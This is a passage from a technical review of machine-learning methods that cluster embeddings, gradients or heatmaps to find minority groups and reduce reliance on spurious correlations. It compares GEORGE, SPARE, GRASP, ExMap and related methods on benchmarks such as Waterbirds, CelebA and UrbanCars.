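The CelebA result does not test the theory either, because the theory is about outputs. Another explanation for the result is that one epoch at a very low learning rate had hardly changed the pretrained network. Gender already dominated BiT's pretrained embeddings, and using those embeddings repaired GEORGE's result on CelebA. If this explanation is right, SPARE succeeded on CelebA partly because its network had not yet lost the features it learned in pretraining, and clustering before any fine-tuning might do nearly as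 well.

### A spurious attribute that nobody had labelled

Restricted ImageNet, a more realistic test, groups photographs into nine broad classes, such as dogs, frogs and insects. It had no group labels or known spurious attribute. Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from random weights and clustered its outputs after 2, 4, 6 and 8 epochs. They noticed that the network misclassified many frogs as insects. At epoch 8, one of the two insect clusters visibly consisted of insects on green leaves, and heatmaps of the network's attention confirmed that it relied on the leaves.

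They then labelled the backgrounds of the insects and frogs by hand to measure the results:

| Method | Recall of minority examples | Accuracy on minority insects | Accuracy on minority frogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 91.7% | 80.8% |
| GEORGE | 85.4% | 89.4% | 80.8% |
| SPARE | 92.8% | 92.9% | 92.3% |

SPARE's higher recall is more impressive because the other methods had the advantage of tuning on these new labels. The gain on frogs is somewhat uncertain because the test group may be small. All the frog accuracies in the comparison are multiples of 1/26, which suggests that the group contained only 26 images and that the improvement amounts to three more correct classifications.

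The clusters also resemble a split by difficulty. SPARE divided each of the nine classes in two, and the network's training accuracy was 99% or 100% in one cluster and 9% to 64% in the other. For insects, accuracy was 100% on 18,974 images and 36% on the other 7,026. A person had to look at the images to see that leaves explained the insect split, and the other classes may have split for different reasons.

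An accuracy gap between groups can appear early in training without a spurious attribute. Bell and Sagun (2023), in *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities*, built a two-class task from two groups of equal size. In the easy group, the network had to tell flowers from aquatic mammals, and in the hard one, medium-sized mammals from carnivores. Group membership gave no information about the class, but the gap in test accuracy between the groups still peaked after a few steps, then declined slightly and levelled off. Bell and Sagun did not use clustering, but SPARE would probably separate flowers from medium-sized mammals here, although neither is a misleading cue.

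### Does late training erase the groups?

A common argument for clustering early is based on *neural collapse*. When training continues long after a network classifies every training example correctly, the embeddings of each class often shrink towards a single point. The usual measure, NC1, compares the spread within classes with the spread between them, and it approaches zero as the classes collapse. If all the embeddings in a class were identical, no algorithm could split them into subgroups.

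However, shrinking alone doesn't make the groups harder to separate. K-means gives the same clusters if all distances within a class become a thousand times smaller, and GEORGE clusters each class separately, so the distance to other classes doesn't matter. Collapse is a problem only if it shrinks the differences between groups more than other variation within the class, or makes those differences too small to measure.

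Groups can survive in the embeddings late in training. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu merged CIFAR-10 classes and trained a network on the merged labels. Clustering recovered the original classes even though the network had collapsed by the usual measures, and the separation was still visible after 1,000 epochs. But they also found that the structure of the images appears in the embeddings earlier than that of the labels. When they randomly split each of the ten original classes into two labels, the embeddings first moved towards ten clusters, not twenty.

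Whether subgroups stay separate depends on how different they are. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu also trained on CIFAR-100 with its official broad classes, which combine similar things. Bicycles and motorcycles stayed mixed, as did crabs and lobsters, while buses and trains were separate from the bicycles. Classes combined at random separated much better. The separation also depended on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights, and it did not appear in VGG, an older image network.

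The collapse may not happen on the datasets that matter here. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) expected to find collapse and used it to explain why retraining the last layer helps minority groups. They measured NC1 on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets. NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then stayed roughly constant, even after more than three times the usual amount of training. However, they measured 100,352 values per image, apparently 2,048 features at each of 49 positions. The usual embedding averages over these positions and could be more collapsed.

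Other results support this. In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained networks for 500 epochs on ordinary CIFAR-10 and on a version with a spurious attribute that misleads in 5% of images. The embeddings collapsed on the ordinary data. On the biased data, the collapse began quickly but stalled after about 60 epochs, because the minority examples did not join the rest of their class. This favors late clustering, since the minority's embeddings stay separate from the others in their class. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) reports that collapse also depends on the difficulty of the task. The ratio of variation within classes to variation between them is around 0.0001 on simple digits but above 1 on a hard subset of ImageNet.

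The spurious attribute can also remain in the embedding. Qiu and colleagues found that a strongly correlated spurious feature could still be read from the embedding long after the network had learned the core feature. When the correlation was about 60%, the spurious feature faded as training went on, but early clustering would still have little advantage because the theory predicts only a small gap in the output at that correlation.

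The case for clustering early is stronger when the method uses the model's outputs. A large network eventually memorises its minority examples and assigns them to the right class, which removes much of the difference in outputs that SPARE relies on. GEORGE's strong penalty on the weights limited this memorisation on Waterbirds. The full embedding can still separate a memorised waterbird on land from waterbirds on water, so the best time to cluster probably depends on whether the method clusters outputs or embeddings.

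Even signals from the end of training can identify minority examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) flags images by how a fully trained model responds to small changes in them. On Waterbirds, the method flagged about twice as many images as there are true minority examples, but retraining still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%. This result comes from a single run on one dataset and is well below SPARE's 91.6%.

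## What do clusters capture when several attributes vary at once?

More than one attribute of an image may correlate with its class. Clustering can then separate images by one of these attributes but not the others, and retraining on such clusters can lower accuracy on images where one of the other attributes is typical of a different class.

### Purity on faces

The most favourable evidence comes from Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*. They trained an ERM network to tell blond from non-blond people in CelebA and ran k-means on its embeddings of the training images. Unlike GEORGE, they clustered both classes together. They then measured the purity of the clusters, once for gender and once for hair colour:

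| Number of clusters | Purity for gender | Purity for hair colour | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96.48% | 95.55% | 0.93 |
| 8 | 97.32% | 97.01% | 0.31 |
| 16 | 97.80% | 97.00% | 0.80 |

Gender purity is higher in every row, although the network never received gender labels. Le and colleagues take this as support for their hypothesis that spurious attributes shape the clusters.

The figures are less impressive than they look, because gender and hair colour nearly coincide in these data. The paper's appendix lists 74,560 training images, fewer than half of CelebA's usual 162,770:

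| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Non-blond | 1,558 | 53,483 |
| Blond | 18,417 | 1,102 |

Splitting these images by hair colour alone gives a gender purity of (53,483 + 18,417) / 74,560 = 96.4%, almost exactly what k-means reached with four clusters. On the usual training set, the same split gives only 58%, because non-blond women are the largest group there. The paper's main text gives different group shares, but its ERM results fit the counts above. The network classified only 78.5% of non-blond women correctly, which suggests they were rare in training.

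The difference between the two purities is more informative than either one alone. Suppose each of the four clusters consists mainly of non-blond men or mainly of blond women. Then only the 2,660 images of non-blond women and blond men can make the purities differ. A difference of 0.93 points means that about 1,680 of these images (63%) were in clusters that matched their gender and 980 (37%) were in clusters that matched their hair colour. Gender therefore affected their placement somewhat more than hair colour did.

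The evidence on what clusters capture when several attributes vary at once is a two-dimensional map of the embeddings. On this map, young people and people with beards occupy different regions of the non-blond class, and eight k-means clusters roughly match those regions. To make the map easier to read, Le and colleagues left out everyone with more than one of the marked attributes (female, young, bearded). This removed young women and young men with beards, so the map can't show whether the clusters separate overlapping attributes.

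The number of clusters also affected retraining. Their method, which draws a balanced set of images from across the clusters, had low and unstable worst-group accuracy with fewer than eight clusters, but was fairly stable with eight or more.

Overlap between attributes can also make the problem easier. The ERM network correctly classified 48.5% of blond men and 42.3% of blond people with beards. Group DRO with labels for gender alone raised these figures to 88.7% and 86.0%. It had no labels for beards, but nearly everyone with a beard is a man, so correcting for gender also corrected for beards. The test set contains only 64 blond people with beards, so the accuracy for this group is imprecise, but a 44-point gain is far too large to be chance.

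### Two independent attributes in UrbanCars

In UrbanCars, the background and the object beside the car are independent of each other within each class, so correcting for one does nothing to correct for the other. The 4,000 training images of a class divide as follows:

| | Usual object | Misleading object |
|---|---|---|
| Usual background | 3,610 | 190 |
| Misleading background | 190 | 10 |

Three gaps measure how much a model relies on these attributes. Each is the accuracy on one kind of image minus the average accuracy on data with the training proportions:

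- The *background gap* uses images where only the background misleads.
- The *object gap* uses images where only the object misleads.
- The *combined gap* uses images where both mislead.

Chakraborty and colleagues report the gaps below. A model with an average accuracy of 98% and a combined gap of −69 is right on only 29% of the images where both attributes mislead. They used GEORGE only to find the clusters and DFR to retrain the model. ExMap clusters heatmaps instead of embeddings. The last three rows show DFR with true group labels.

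| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | −8.2 | −14.2 | −69.0 |
| GEORGE with DFR | −7.0 | −15.4 | −63.4 |
| ExMap with DFR | −5.9 | −9.9 | −30.7 |
| DFR aimed at the background | −0.3 | −29.2 | −33.2 |
| DFR aimed at the object | −16.3 | −0.5 | −19.1 |
| DFR aimed at both | −4.6 | −5.4 | −14.2 |

GEORGE barely improved on ERM, and its object gap was slightly worse. This could mean that its clusters weakly followed the background, although changes of about one point may be noise. ExMap reduced all three gaps and more than halved the combined one, so its clusters probably captured some information about both attributes.

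GEORGE did much better when only one attribute was spurious. Chakraborty and colleagues made two simpler versions of UrbanCars to test this. GEORGE with DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 55.6% to 69.1% when only the background was spurious, and from 50.8% to 76.9% when only the object was. So its clusters were useful for either attribute alone, but with both present the combined gap shrank by less than six points.

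The retraining method doesn't seem to be the reason. Yang and colleagues, who introduced SPARE, list a worst-group accuracy of 35.2% and an average accuracy of 97.9% for GEORGE with group DRO. The combined gap is −62.7, close to the result with DFR.

SPARE has the smallest published object and combined gaps of any method here that infers its groups. The next table gives Yang and colleagues' results, followed by a later re-run from *Peel, Don't Whack*. The epoch is when each method inferred its groups.

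| Method | Background gap | Object gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just Train Twice, epoch 1 | −8.1 | −13.3 | −40.1 |
| Just Train Twice, epoch 2 | −23.3 | −5.3 | −52.1 |
| EIIL, epoch 1 | −4.2 | −24.7 | −44.9 |
| EIIL, epoch 2 | −21.5 | −6.8 | −49.6 |
| SPARE, epoch 2 | −5.3 | −3.1 | −8.9 |
| SPARE, re-run in 2026 | −7.3 | −6.1 | −45.4 |

*Peel, Don't Whack* re-ran SPARE with the optimiser from SPARE's own paper but got a combined gap five times as large. One possible reason is that it ran SPARE without group labels, whereas Yang and colleagues chose the clustering epoch using validation images with group labels. SPARE's original figures are also inconsistent. Yang and colleagues calculate worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by adding the largest gap to the average accuracy, which for SPARE gives 96.6 − 8.9 = 87.7%. They report 76.9%, which would correspond to a gap of −19.7. The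 reported gap of −8.9 therefore looks too small, and it is unclear how far SPARE outperforms the other methods.

Comparing results across papers is risky because their set-ups differ. On UrbanCars, DFR's worst-group accuracy is 44.5% in the SPARE paper, where DFR retrains on balanced data taken from the training set, and 86.9% in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Just Train Twice scores 55.8% in the SPARE paper and 71.2% in *Peel, Don't Whack*. Comparing GEORGE with ExMap is safer because Chakraborty and colleagues ran both with the same retraining method.

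### Why fixing one shortcut can make another worse

DFR doubled the object gap from −14.2 to −29.2 when it corrected for the background, and doubled the background gap from −8.2 to −16.3 when it corrected for the object. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, which introduced UrbanCars, is named after this effect.

*Peel, Don't Whack* explains the effect with a simple linear model. Each feature agrees with the class with some probability p, and the features are independent given the class. Logistic regression then gives each feature a weight of ln(p / (1 − p)). A spurious attribute that agrees in 95% of images has a weight of ln 19 ≈ 2.9, while a core feature that agrees in, say, 88% has a weight of about 2.0. For images whose core feature indicates the right class, the model adds the weights of the features that indicate the same class and subtracts the others. Its prediction is correct if the total is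 positive.

| Image | No attribute corrected | Background corrected | Both corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither attribute misleads | 7.9 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Only the background misleads | 2.0 | 4.9 | 2.0 |
| Only the object misleads | 2.0 | −0.9 | 2.0 |
| Both mislead | −3.9 | −0.9 | 2.0 |

Before any correction, the model classifies a car with a misleading object correctly because the background cancels the object's vote. Correcting for the background removes this offset. The object's vote stays at 2.9 throughout, so the object can cause more errors without the model relying on it more. In general, a correction makes the model misclassify a group if the group's total was positive but no larger than the vote the correction removed. The lowest total in the table still rises with each correction, from −3.9 to −0.9 to 2.0.

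This matches the DFR results well. With the background corrected, the model predicts equal totals for images where only the object misleads and images where both the object and the background do, and the corresponding gaps were −29.2 and −33.2. With the object corrected, the two gaps that should be equal were −16.3 and −19.1.

*Peel, Don't Whack* also tested the prediction on a version of Waterbirds with a watermark as a second spurious attribute. Training on images with swapped backgrounds raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading watermark from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark raised worst-group accuracy to 85.8%, but lowered accuracy on birds with a misleading background from 91.9% to 86.2%. Correcting for both attributes raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%.

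Reweighting can add a second problem. Suppose a method finds exactly the 200 images of a class with a misleading background and gives them as much weight as the other 3,800. The background no longer predicts the class, but 190 of those 200 images have the usual object, so the object still matches the class in 95% of the reweighted data. Yang and colleagues argue that Just Train Twice and EIIL make this worse by finding only part of the minority. They have to give that small set a very large weight, which also magnifies any other correlation in it.

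Inferring the groups one epoch later can change which attribute benefits. When Just Train Twice inferred its groups after one epoch, the background gap was −8.1 and the object gap was −13.3. After two epochs, they were −23.3 and −5.3. EIIL showed a similar reversal. Someone who measured only the object gap would conclude that two epochs worked much better than one, although the combined gap got worse for both methods.

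### Which groups are good enough?

The UrbanCars example shows that a perfect split on one attribute may be insufficient. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) gives two criteria that make this precise. The paper studies methods that first infer groups and then look for features whose relation to the class is the same in every group. These methods should be able to detect a spurious attribute because it should predict the class better in some groups than in others, while a core feature should predict it equally well in all of them.

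These groups usually contain examples of both classes, unlike GEORGE's clusters. A method that clusters within classes could build such groups by pairing clusters across classes, for example waterbirds on water with landbirds on land.

The first criterion is *falsity exposure*. Let h be anything computed from the spurious features, such as the colour of an object or a combination of colour and background. If h has the same relation to the class Y in every group g,

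P(Y | h, g) = P(Y | h, g′) for all groups g and g′,

then h must carry no information about the class at all, so P(Y | h) = P(Y). In other words, every spurious feature that helps predict the class must change its relation to the class between groups. If one doesn't, it passes for a core feature, and the best model under the method's own objective will use it.

The second criterion is *label balance*, which requires the ratio of the classes to be the same in every group. Suppose a certain beak shape is twice as common among waterbirds as among landbirds. A bird with this beak shape has a 67% chance of being a waterbird in a group with equal numbers of both, but a 95% chance in a group that is 90% waterbirds. The beak shape is a core feature, but its relation to the class appears to change between the groups, so the method penalises it as if it were spurious.

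Chen and colleagues prove that groups must meet both criteria to guarantee a model free of the spurious features, assuming that the core and spurious features are independent within each class.

### A spurious feature with two parts

Many methods split the data into a majority, where a biased model's prediction matches the label, and a minority, where it doesn't. Chen and colleagues show that this split can satisfy label balance and still fail falsity exposure. In their example, the spurious feature has two parts that are independent given the class, and one is more reliable than the other.

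They built a dataset of this kind from handwritten digits. The digit's colour agrees with the label in 90% of training images, and the position of a small black patch agrees in 70%. A model that uses only these two cues follows the colour whenever they conflict. In such a conflict, the colour is right with probability

0.9 × 0.3 / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7) = 79%.

The patch therefore never changes the prediction, and the majority consists of exactly those images whose colour agrees with the label. Out of 1,000 images:

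| Group | Patch agrees with label | Patch disagrees | Share that agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (colour agrees) | 630 | 270 | 70% |
| Minority (colour disagrees) | 70 | 30 | 70% |

Each group has equal numbers of the two classes, so the groups satisfy label balance. The relation between colour and label reverses from one group to the other, which shows that colour is spurious. But the patch agrees with the label for 70% of the examples in each group, so a method that looks for stable features will keep the patch, no matter how accurately the method inferred the groups.

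UrbanCars has the same structure. Even after splitting the images perfectly by background, the object still matches the class in 95% of the images in each group. The groups have to expose both attributes to satisfy the first criterion, and the rarest combination has only ten training images per class.

Chen and colleagues propose SCILL to meet both criteria. It repeatedly splits the data by the biased model's score until the score no longer predicts the label well within a group. In the ideal version of the digit example, this separates all four combinations of colour and patch. SCILL then reweights the examples so that every group has the same class ratio.

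On test images where neither colour nor patch predicts the label, ERM scored 50.6%, no better than guessing. The best possible score is 75%, because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong. A method that looks for stable features scored 63.9% with the exact majority/minority split, and SCILL scored 70.2% with the true spurious features. Both methods used settings tuned on data like the test set. With settings tuned on the inferred groups, their scores were 50.7% and 70.9%, so the incomplete split gave no benefit. Deliberately miscalculating the class weights cut SCILL's 70.2% to 59.4%, so label balance also matters.

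Real data can greatly violate label balance. Chen and colleagues applied EIIL to MNLI, a text dataset for predicting whether one sentence follows from another. In one of the two inferred groups, the first label was 2.87 times as common as the second, and in the other it was 0.17 times as common. Correcting the class weights alone did not improve accuracy on test sentences without the spurious correlation, but SCILL raised it to 69.1%, from 64.9% with ERM.

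### The data do not show which attribute is spurious

The two criteria can guide the choice of groups only if someone already knows which features are spurious. Clustering can't provide this knowledge, because even clusters that matched every attribute perfectly wouldn't show which attribute will stop predicting the class after deployment.

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) study a formal version of this problem in *ZIN*. Their data come from several *environments*, such as hospitals or years, and the spurious attribute predicts the label better in some than in others. If the environment of each example is recorded, a method can look for the feature whose relation to the label stays the same across environments. Lin and colleagues ask whether this is still possible when the data are pooled without environment labels.

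Their counterexample uses images of digits with two binary features, the digit's shape and its colour. In the pooled data, each feature may or may not agree with the label:

| | Colour agrees | Colour disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Shape agrees | 63.75% | 11.25% |
| Shape disagrees | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Two different processes produce exactly these proportions, each with two equally large environments:

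- In the first, shape is the core feature. It agrees with the label in 75% of images in both environments. Colour agrees in 80% of images in one environment and 90% in the other, for an average of 85%.
- In the second, colour is the core feature. It agrees with the label in 85% of images in both environments. Shape agrees in 80% of images in one and 70% in the other, for an average of 75%.

Under both processes, shape and colour both agree with the label in 0.75 × 0.85 = 63.75% of the pooled images, and the other three entries also match. The two distributions are therefore identical, so a method that receives only the images and their labels must give the same answer for both processes, and that answer is wrong for at least one of them. More data can't help.

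Lin and colleagues prove that any pooled distribution of the kind they study could also have been generated by another process with different core features, which include at least part of what was spurious in the original process.

The experiments test the counterexample on Colored MNIST, which follows the first process, and a new dataset called MCOLOR, which follows the second. The spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of the test images.

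| Method | Test accuracy, Colored MNIST | Test accuracy, MCOLOR |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL, which infers its own groups | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| Invariant risk minimisation with true environments | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM with only the core feature | 72.1% | 85.0% |

EIIL works on Colored MNIST because it treats the feature ERM relies on as spurious. It does the same on MCOLOR, where that feature is the core one, and performs far worse than ERM. The 15% of MCOLOR images whose colour doesn't match the label are mislabelled, so giving them extra weight emphasizes wrong labels. Only the method given the true environments does well on both datasets.

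The result applies to clustered embeddings too, because a network trained on the images and labels contains no record of which process produced the data. Pretraining adds outside information about which images look alike, but not about which attribute defines the task. A person who knows the task can often tell which attribute is spurious by looking at the clusters. For example, someone who knows that the task is to recognise insects will see that green leaves are a spurious cue.

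### When simplicity and errors supply the missing assumption

The usual reply is that clustering methods do make an extra assumption, which often holds. SPARE assumes that a network learns the spurious attribute first and that small clusters contain the images where this attribute is misleading. Just Train Twice and EIIL assume that the first model relies mainly on the spurious attribute, so its errors or losses identify the minority. Lin and colleagues accept that such assumptions explain why these methods work on the datasets their inventors chose, but object that the assumptions often go unstated and may not hold elsewhere.

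The assumption fails if, for example, the core feature predicts the training labels better than the spurious feature does. Lin and colleagues varied how well each feature predicted the labels in a simulation where the spurious feature's reliability changed halfway through the data. The table shows accuracy in the worst of four test environments, ordered by how much more often the spurious feature agreed with the label than the core feature did.

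| Core feature agrees | Spurious feature agrees, on average | ERM | EIIL | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 85% | 57.3% | 16.8% | −40.5 |
| 90% | 90% | 42.0% | 46.7% | +4.7 |
| 80% | 85% | 25.8% | 49.2% | +23.3 |
| 90% | 95% | 23.4% | 53.8% | +30.4 |
| 80% | 90% | 15.1% | 56.4% | +41.3 |
| 80% | 95% | 7.6% | 59.4% | +51.8 |

EIIL helped most when the spurious feature had the largest advantage and did serious harm when the core feature was the better predictor. Someone who doesn't know the spurious attribute can't check which case applies. On real data, EIIL raised accuracy on satellite images from a new continent from 58.3% to 64.8%, but it also raised the worst squared error in predicting house prices from 0.67 to 1.39.

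Several spurious attributes can also mask one another. An ERM model on UrbanCars has an average accuracy of about 98% and a background gap of −8.2, so it is right on nearly 90% of images where only the background is misleading. The object and the car itself outweigh the background, so searching for this group among the model's errors on comparable images would miss most of it. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports an extreme case of the same problem, with eight spurious attributes in each image. Randomising one of them rarely changed the network's prediction, and a test based on such changes detected none of the eight in three of five runs.

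Using simplicity to identify spurious attributes is also unreliable when one is much easier to learn than another. A network may learn the easier attribute quickly and the harder one at the same time as the core feature. Clusters from early in training would then reveal only the easier attribute, and correcting for it alone can increase the errors caused by the other.

Lin and colleagues' solution is to use additional information about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. This information must meet two conditions. It must not help predict the label once the core features are known, and it must allow the data to be split into groups between which each spurious feature's relation to the label differs. Groups based on the label itself, or on a separate weight for every example as in EIIL, violate the first condition.

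One experiment tested this on a version of CelebA in which the task is to recognise smiling and the spurious attribute is gender. ERM had a worst test accuracy of 47.6%. Using one other attribute, such as whether the person looks young, left it unchanged, but four attributes raised it to 63.5% and seven to 67.3%. Invariant risk minimisation with environments based on the true gender labels reached 75.0%. Using seven attributes closed about 70% of the gap between ERM and this result without gender labels, but it required seven other labels for every image.

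## Does it help to cluster gradients, heatmaps or errors instead?

Lin and colleagues' solution needs extra labels for every image. A trained model provides some extra information without them, because its mistakes and the evidence behind its predictions often differ between groups. GRASP clusters the gradient of each example's loss, ExMap clusters heatmaps of the pixels behind each prediction, and neural classification trees sort examples by whether the model classified them correctly. Each method beats GEORGE on some benchmarks, but the published comparisons overstate how much the new input contributes. All three also depend on the model relying on the spurious attribute.

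### Gradients

The gradient of an example's loss describes how that loss responds to a small change in each of the model's weights. Zeng and colleagues compute it separately for every training example. For logistic regression, which predicts class 1 with probability σ(w·h + b) from an embedding h, the gradient is

(σ(w·h + b) − y) · (h, 1),

where y is the label, 0 or 1. This is the embedding with an extra entry of 1, multiplied by the prediction error. If the model classifies an example confidently and correctly, the error is near 0 and the gradient shrinks towards the origin. If the model is confidently wrong, the error has a size near 1 and the example keeps its distance from the origin.

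The two-dimensional test set where k-means failed earlier shows why this helps. One class has four majority clumps in a column and one minority clump beside them. The other class is its mirror image, with its majority at a first coordinate of 0 and its minority at (1, 4). The following calculation is original and ignores the small spread within each clump. Logistic regression fitted to these data uses only the first coordinate, which predicts the right class for 80% of examples, so the model's error is 0.2 on each majority example and 0.8 on each minority example.

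| Clump | Group | Error | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) | majority | 0.2 | (0.2, 1.0, 0.2) |
| (1, 3) | majority | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| (1, 2) | majority | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.4, 0.2) |
| (1, 1) | majority | 0.2 | (0.2, 0.2, 0.2) |
| (0, 4) | minority | 0.8 | (0, 3.2, 0.8) |

In the original coordinates, the majority is 4 units long and the minority is 1.4 units from the nearest majority clump. In the gradients, the majority is 0.8 units long and the minority is 2.3 units away. K-means tries to minimize the total squared distance from points to their cluster centers. If each clump counts as one point, that total in the original coordinates is 8.75 for the correct split and 3.0 for the split that joins the minority to the clump at (1, 5), so k-means favors the wrong split. In the gradients, the totals are 0.35 and 2.70, so it favors the correct one.

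The improvement comes entirely from the difference in error between the two groups. If their errors were equal, every gradient would be the original point multiplied by the same number, and k-means would return the same clusters. In this example, the minority's error has to be at least 2.1 times the majority's for k-means to return the correct split. Only the ratio matters, so a model that has nearly memorised its training set can still give useful gradients, as long as its tiny errors are several times larger on the minority.

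Zeng and colleagues raised the ARI of k-means from 0.55 to 0.84 on this test set, and from 0.39 to 0.72 on Waterbirds, by clustering gradients instead of features. For Waterbirds, they took the features from a pretrained ResNet-50 and the gradients from a logistic regression trained on those features.

GRASP uses DBSCAN instead of k-means because DBSCAN can leave outliers unassigned. It compares examples by the angle between their gradients, measured from the mean gradient of the class. In the original coordinates of the example, the class mean lies inside the column of majority clumps. Measured from that mean, the clump at (1, 5) is 44 degrees from the minority but 169 degrees from the clump at (1, 1). The mean gradient lies between the two groups because examples with large errors pull it towards them. Measured from the mean gradient, every majority clump is within 50 degrees of the others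 and at least 135 degrees from the minority.

The comparison with other methods adds two datasets. COMPAS contains 7,214 records for predicting whether someone will reoffend, and its groups combine race and sex. CivilComments contains toxic and non-toxic online comments, and its groups depend on whether a comment mentions an identity such as a religion. The table gives the ARI.

| Method | Waterbirds | COMPAS | CivilComments |
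|---|---|---|---|
| EIIL | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GEORGE | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| DBSCAN on features | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| GRASP | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.26 |

GRASP is ahead on every dataset, although only slightly on CivilComments. But its ARI of 0.75 on Waterbirds may not mean that it found the birds on unusual backgrounds. The paper defines the ARI over all examples in a dataset, both classes together. By that definition, leaving each Waterbirds class as a single group scores 0.87, because 95% of each class belongs to one group, and splitting off a random 5% of each class scores 0.77. Both are higher than GRASP's score, which may mainly reflect that GRASP, unlike k-means on features, did not cut the large groups into pieces. The paper also plots the ARI for single classes. If its tables average those values instead, the two baselines would score about 0 and GRASP's result would be strong.

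The result on the synthetic data is better evidence for clustering gradients, since k-means scored 0.84 there and leaving the classes undivided would score 0.68. But GRASP's own combination of DBSCAN and angles scored only 0.69. On Waterbirds, retraining on GRASP's groups also gave lower worst-group accuracy than retraining on GEORGE's.

Zeng and colleagues designed GRASP to cope with bad data. A mislabelled image has a large error, just like a minority image, so methods that use only errors confuse the two. A gradient also depends on where the image lies in the embedding, so an isolated outlier can be told apart from a minority group. They tested this by flipping labels or distorting images in 5% of the Waterbirds data. GRASP's ARI stayed the same to four decimal places, which is hard to explain after a change of that size. Mislabelled images also may not be isolated. Flipping 2% of the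 labels mislabels about 70 landbirds on land as waterbirds, which is more than the 56 real waterbirds on land.

Zeng and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's conclusion that GRASP can't reveal subgroups within the majority, because shrinking the correctly classified examples also erases the structure among them. They consider this harmless for worst-group accuracy but a drawback for exploring a dataset. It could still harm accuracy when there are several spurious attributes, because a group the model now classifies well may become the worst one after a correction.

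Later work clusters gradients for other purposes. *GradientSpace* (2025) groups a language model's fine-tuning examples by the similarity of their gradients and trains a separate expert on each group. The grouping is meant to keep conflicting examples apart, not to find minority groups.

### Heatmaps

ExMap clusters heatmaps that show which pixels contributed to each prediction. It computes them by *layer-wise relevance propagation* (LRP), which passes the network's output score backwards one layer at a time. The part of the score that reaches a neuron is called its relevance. LRP divides this among the neurons that feed into it, in proportion to what they contributed. For example, if a neuron has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, they receive 4 and 2. The relevance that reaches the pixels forms the heatmap.

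ExMap computes heatmaps for the validation images, often at reduced resolution, and groups them by spectral clustering. It sets the number of clusters from the largest gap between successive eigenvalues of the graph Laplacian. It clusters both classes together because that worked better than clustering each separately, then divides every cluster by class. Any retraining method can use the resulting pseudo-groups, and the usual choice is DFR.

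Clustering heatmaps is meant to reduce entanglement. Chakraborty and colleagues describe the information in embeddings as "highly entangled" because embeddings contain features that are irrelevant to the prediction. A heatmap should leave those features out, so differences in pose or species should not obscure the spurious attribute unless the network uses them to make its prediction.

The paper's own results support this argument only modestly. The experiments use DFR to retrain on both clusters of embeddings and clusters of heatmaps, so the comparison is fairly clean. The figures are worst-group accuracies, and the last column uses true group labels.

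| Dataset | ERM | Embedding clusters | Heatmap clusters | True groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 76.8% | 91.7% | 92.5% | 92.1% |
| CelebA | 41.1% | 83.3% | 84.4% | 86.9% |
| Colored MNIST | 39.6% | 71.7% | 72.5% | 74.2% |
| UrbanCars, background only | 55.6% | 69.1% | 71.4% | 77.5% |
| UrbanCars, object only | 50.8% | 76.9% | 79.2% | 84.7% |

Clustering heatmaps instead of embeddings adds about one point on the first three datasets and 2.3 points on each version of UrbanCars. These gains are probably real, since the standard deviations over five runs were between 0.1 and 0.9 points. But embedding clusters already closed 92% of the gap between ERM and true groups on CelebA, which would be very unlikely if entanglement had badly damaged them.

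GEORGE originally reached only 53.7% on CelebA, almost 30 points less than the embedding clusters here. Chakraborty and colleagues clustered embeddings reduced by UMAP instead of the loss component, allowed more clusters, and retrained with DFR instead of group DRO. The table doesn't separate the effects of these changes, but together they made a far larger difference than the switch to heatmaps.

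We can learn almost nothing about the quality of either set of clusters from the Waterbirds row. Both methods retrained on the validation set, which has 467 landbirds on land and 466 on water, and 133 waterbirds on each background. The background doesn't predict the class in these images, so even random clusters would give DFR a suitable retraining set. This also explains how ExMap could slightly outperform the true groups, and why replacing spectral clustering with k-means made no difference on this dataset. CelebA and Colored MNIST are better tests because their validation sets are as skewed as their training sets.

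Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the models on Waterbirds images with the background removed. Average accuracy fell by 17.5 points with ExMap, 23.3 with embedding clusters and 29.9 with true groups. They take the smaller drop as evidence that ExMap relies less on the background. But 78% of the test images show landbirds, so a model that always predicted "landbird" would score about 78%, and ExMap scored 78.5%. True groups identify the background perfectly but produced the largest drop, which suggests the test measures something other than the quality of the groups.

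Later comparisons also show small differences. *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* ran ExMap on U-MNIST and got 96.7% worst-group accuracy, compared with the 95.7% that Sohoni and colleagues reported for GEORGE. ExMap is faster, though. On the same hardware, it took 70 minutes on CelebA and GEORGE took 337, mostly because GEORGE trains a second network while DFR retrains one layer. *Beyond Metadata* (2026), which looks for hidden subgroups in medical images, still includes ExMap among its baselines.

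### When would two groups share a heatmap?

Two groups have similar heatmaps if the network ignores the attribute that distinguishes them. This is useful because an attribute the network ignores does no harm.

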